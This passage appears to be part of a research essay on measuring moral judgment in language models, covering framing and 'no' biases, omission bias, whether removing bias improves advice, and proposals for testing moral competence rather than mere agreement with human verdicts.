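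We can be more confident that people lack an overall lean towards "no" than that they lack the separate tendencies behind it. Cheung and colleagues put their reversed questions to people, but nobody has given people the full set with the order reversed and letters in place of words. Huang includes human choice rates only as context and says the aim was not to compare models with people.

People whose overall lean is near zero may still have tendencies that cancel out. Suppose they lean towards answering "yes" by 0.10 and towards the last option by 0.10. If "no" comes last, these work against each other and the total is zero.

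Testing this wouldn't require a very large study. If 800 people each answered one question about the same dilemma, with 100 assigned to each of the eight versions in Huang's letter test, the margin of error on verdict attachment would be about 0.07. That would be small enough to distinguish a human tendency of 0.10 from GPT-5.6 Luna's +0.42, although researchers would need to repeat the study with other dilemmas.

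### Whether less bias means better judgment

Removing a bias might not make a model a better advisor, whether or not people share the bias. Dentella and colleagues question two assumptions behind efforts to remove cognitive biases from models: that these biases do nothing useful for people, and that a model without them would be neutral.

They dispute the first assumption, arguing that biases often help people reach satisfactory decisions. A doctor might describe a treatment in terms of survival because it compares well with the alternatives, so a patient who responds to the wording may be responding to real information. This is a reasonable defence of how people interpret their doctors, but it doesn't apply when an experiment assigns the wording at random or when a chatbot user happens to ask "Do I stay?" instead of "Do I leave?"

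Dentella and colleagues challenge the second assumption with the example of a self-driving car that will hit three pedestrians unless it turns and hits one. A car with a bias towards inaction will drive straight on. But a car without that bias still needs a rule for choosing, and saving the larger number is also a moral position. They contrast this with gender stereotypes, which most people agree developers should reduce and which developers can reduce by balancing the training data. There is no such agreement about what should replace a cognitive bias.

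Dentella and colleagues extend their argument to biases found only in models, including the "no" bias, but the argument is much weaker there. A developer can fix contradictory answers about the roommate without deciding whether you should help. The model only has to recommend the same action under both wordings, or say that the choice is too close to call. Correcting omission bias requires a stronger moral assumption, because people who distinguish doing harm from allowing it may think that the default matters.

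Omission bias is different from the caution that might be useful in a chatbot, which often knows little about a user's situation. If an operation was already booked, a model that was cautious about surgery would advise cancelling it, whereas a model with omission bias would let it go ahead.

A low omission bias rate doesn't indicate good judgment either. Lee and colleagues say their measure doesn't imply that acting is morally better than not acting, or the reverse.

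### What counts as evidence of moral competence

In *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas and colleagues set a higher standard than consistency, which they call moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news service at co-author Joshua May's university, a model shows moral performance if its answers are morally appropriate, and moral competence if it bases those answers on morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from their use of it on a particular occasion.

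A model may reproduce moral reasoning from its training data without reasoning about the case at hand, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. Answers to well-known dilemmas are poor evidence that a model is reasoning, because it has probably seen both the dilemmas and expert commentary on them. Huang acknowledges that the models in the yes/no study may have been trained on its 20 dilemmas. Haas and colleagues therefore want new questions designed to reveal when a model is only reproducing moral reasoning, such as one involving artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

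Tests should also vary both morally relevant and morally irrelevant details of a case. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues also recommend repeating scenarios with different wordings and answer formats. They cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to the same questions depending on whether they replied briefly in their own words or chose from a list.

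Most tests of framing effects cover only half of this standard. They change something that shouldn't matter and count how often the answer changes. The new wording of Schröder and colleagues' acts changed their meaning, so the ratings should have changed too, but GPT-4o mini's hardly did. If the test had only counted changed answers, the model would have looked extremely reliable. A test of competence needs both relevant and irrelevant changes, and a model should pass only if it responds appropriately to the relevant ones and ignores the rest.

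Moral disagreement is a further difficulty, which Haas and colleagues call pluralism. Norms differ between cultures, so researchers may need separate tests for different cultures, according to UAB Reporter. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a related problem within a single model, which can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. Huang's ratings suggest, however, that models have fairly stable stances on particular dilemmas, though Huang accepts that coherence doesn't establish moral competence.

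May doesn't think current AI systems are morally competent, though future ones might be, and objects to talk of their "moral expertise" before suitable tests exist. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers and found that most evaluations check whether a model's verdicts match people's. That method would reward a model for copying human omission bias.

Other researchers have begun to test how models reach their verdicts. Kilov, Hendy, Guyot and colleagues (2025) criticise the use of ready-made scenarios and score how well a model identifies and weighs the morally relevant features of a case. When they added irrelevant details, several models were worse than people at identifying the relevant ones. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring structural conditions for competence before deciding which values a model should have, and without using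 people as the standard. Frame-consistency could be one such condition, since a researcher can check it without knowing which outcome is right.
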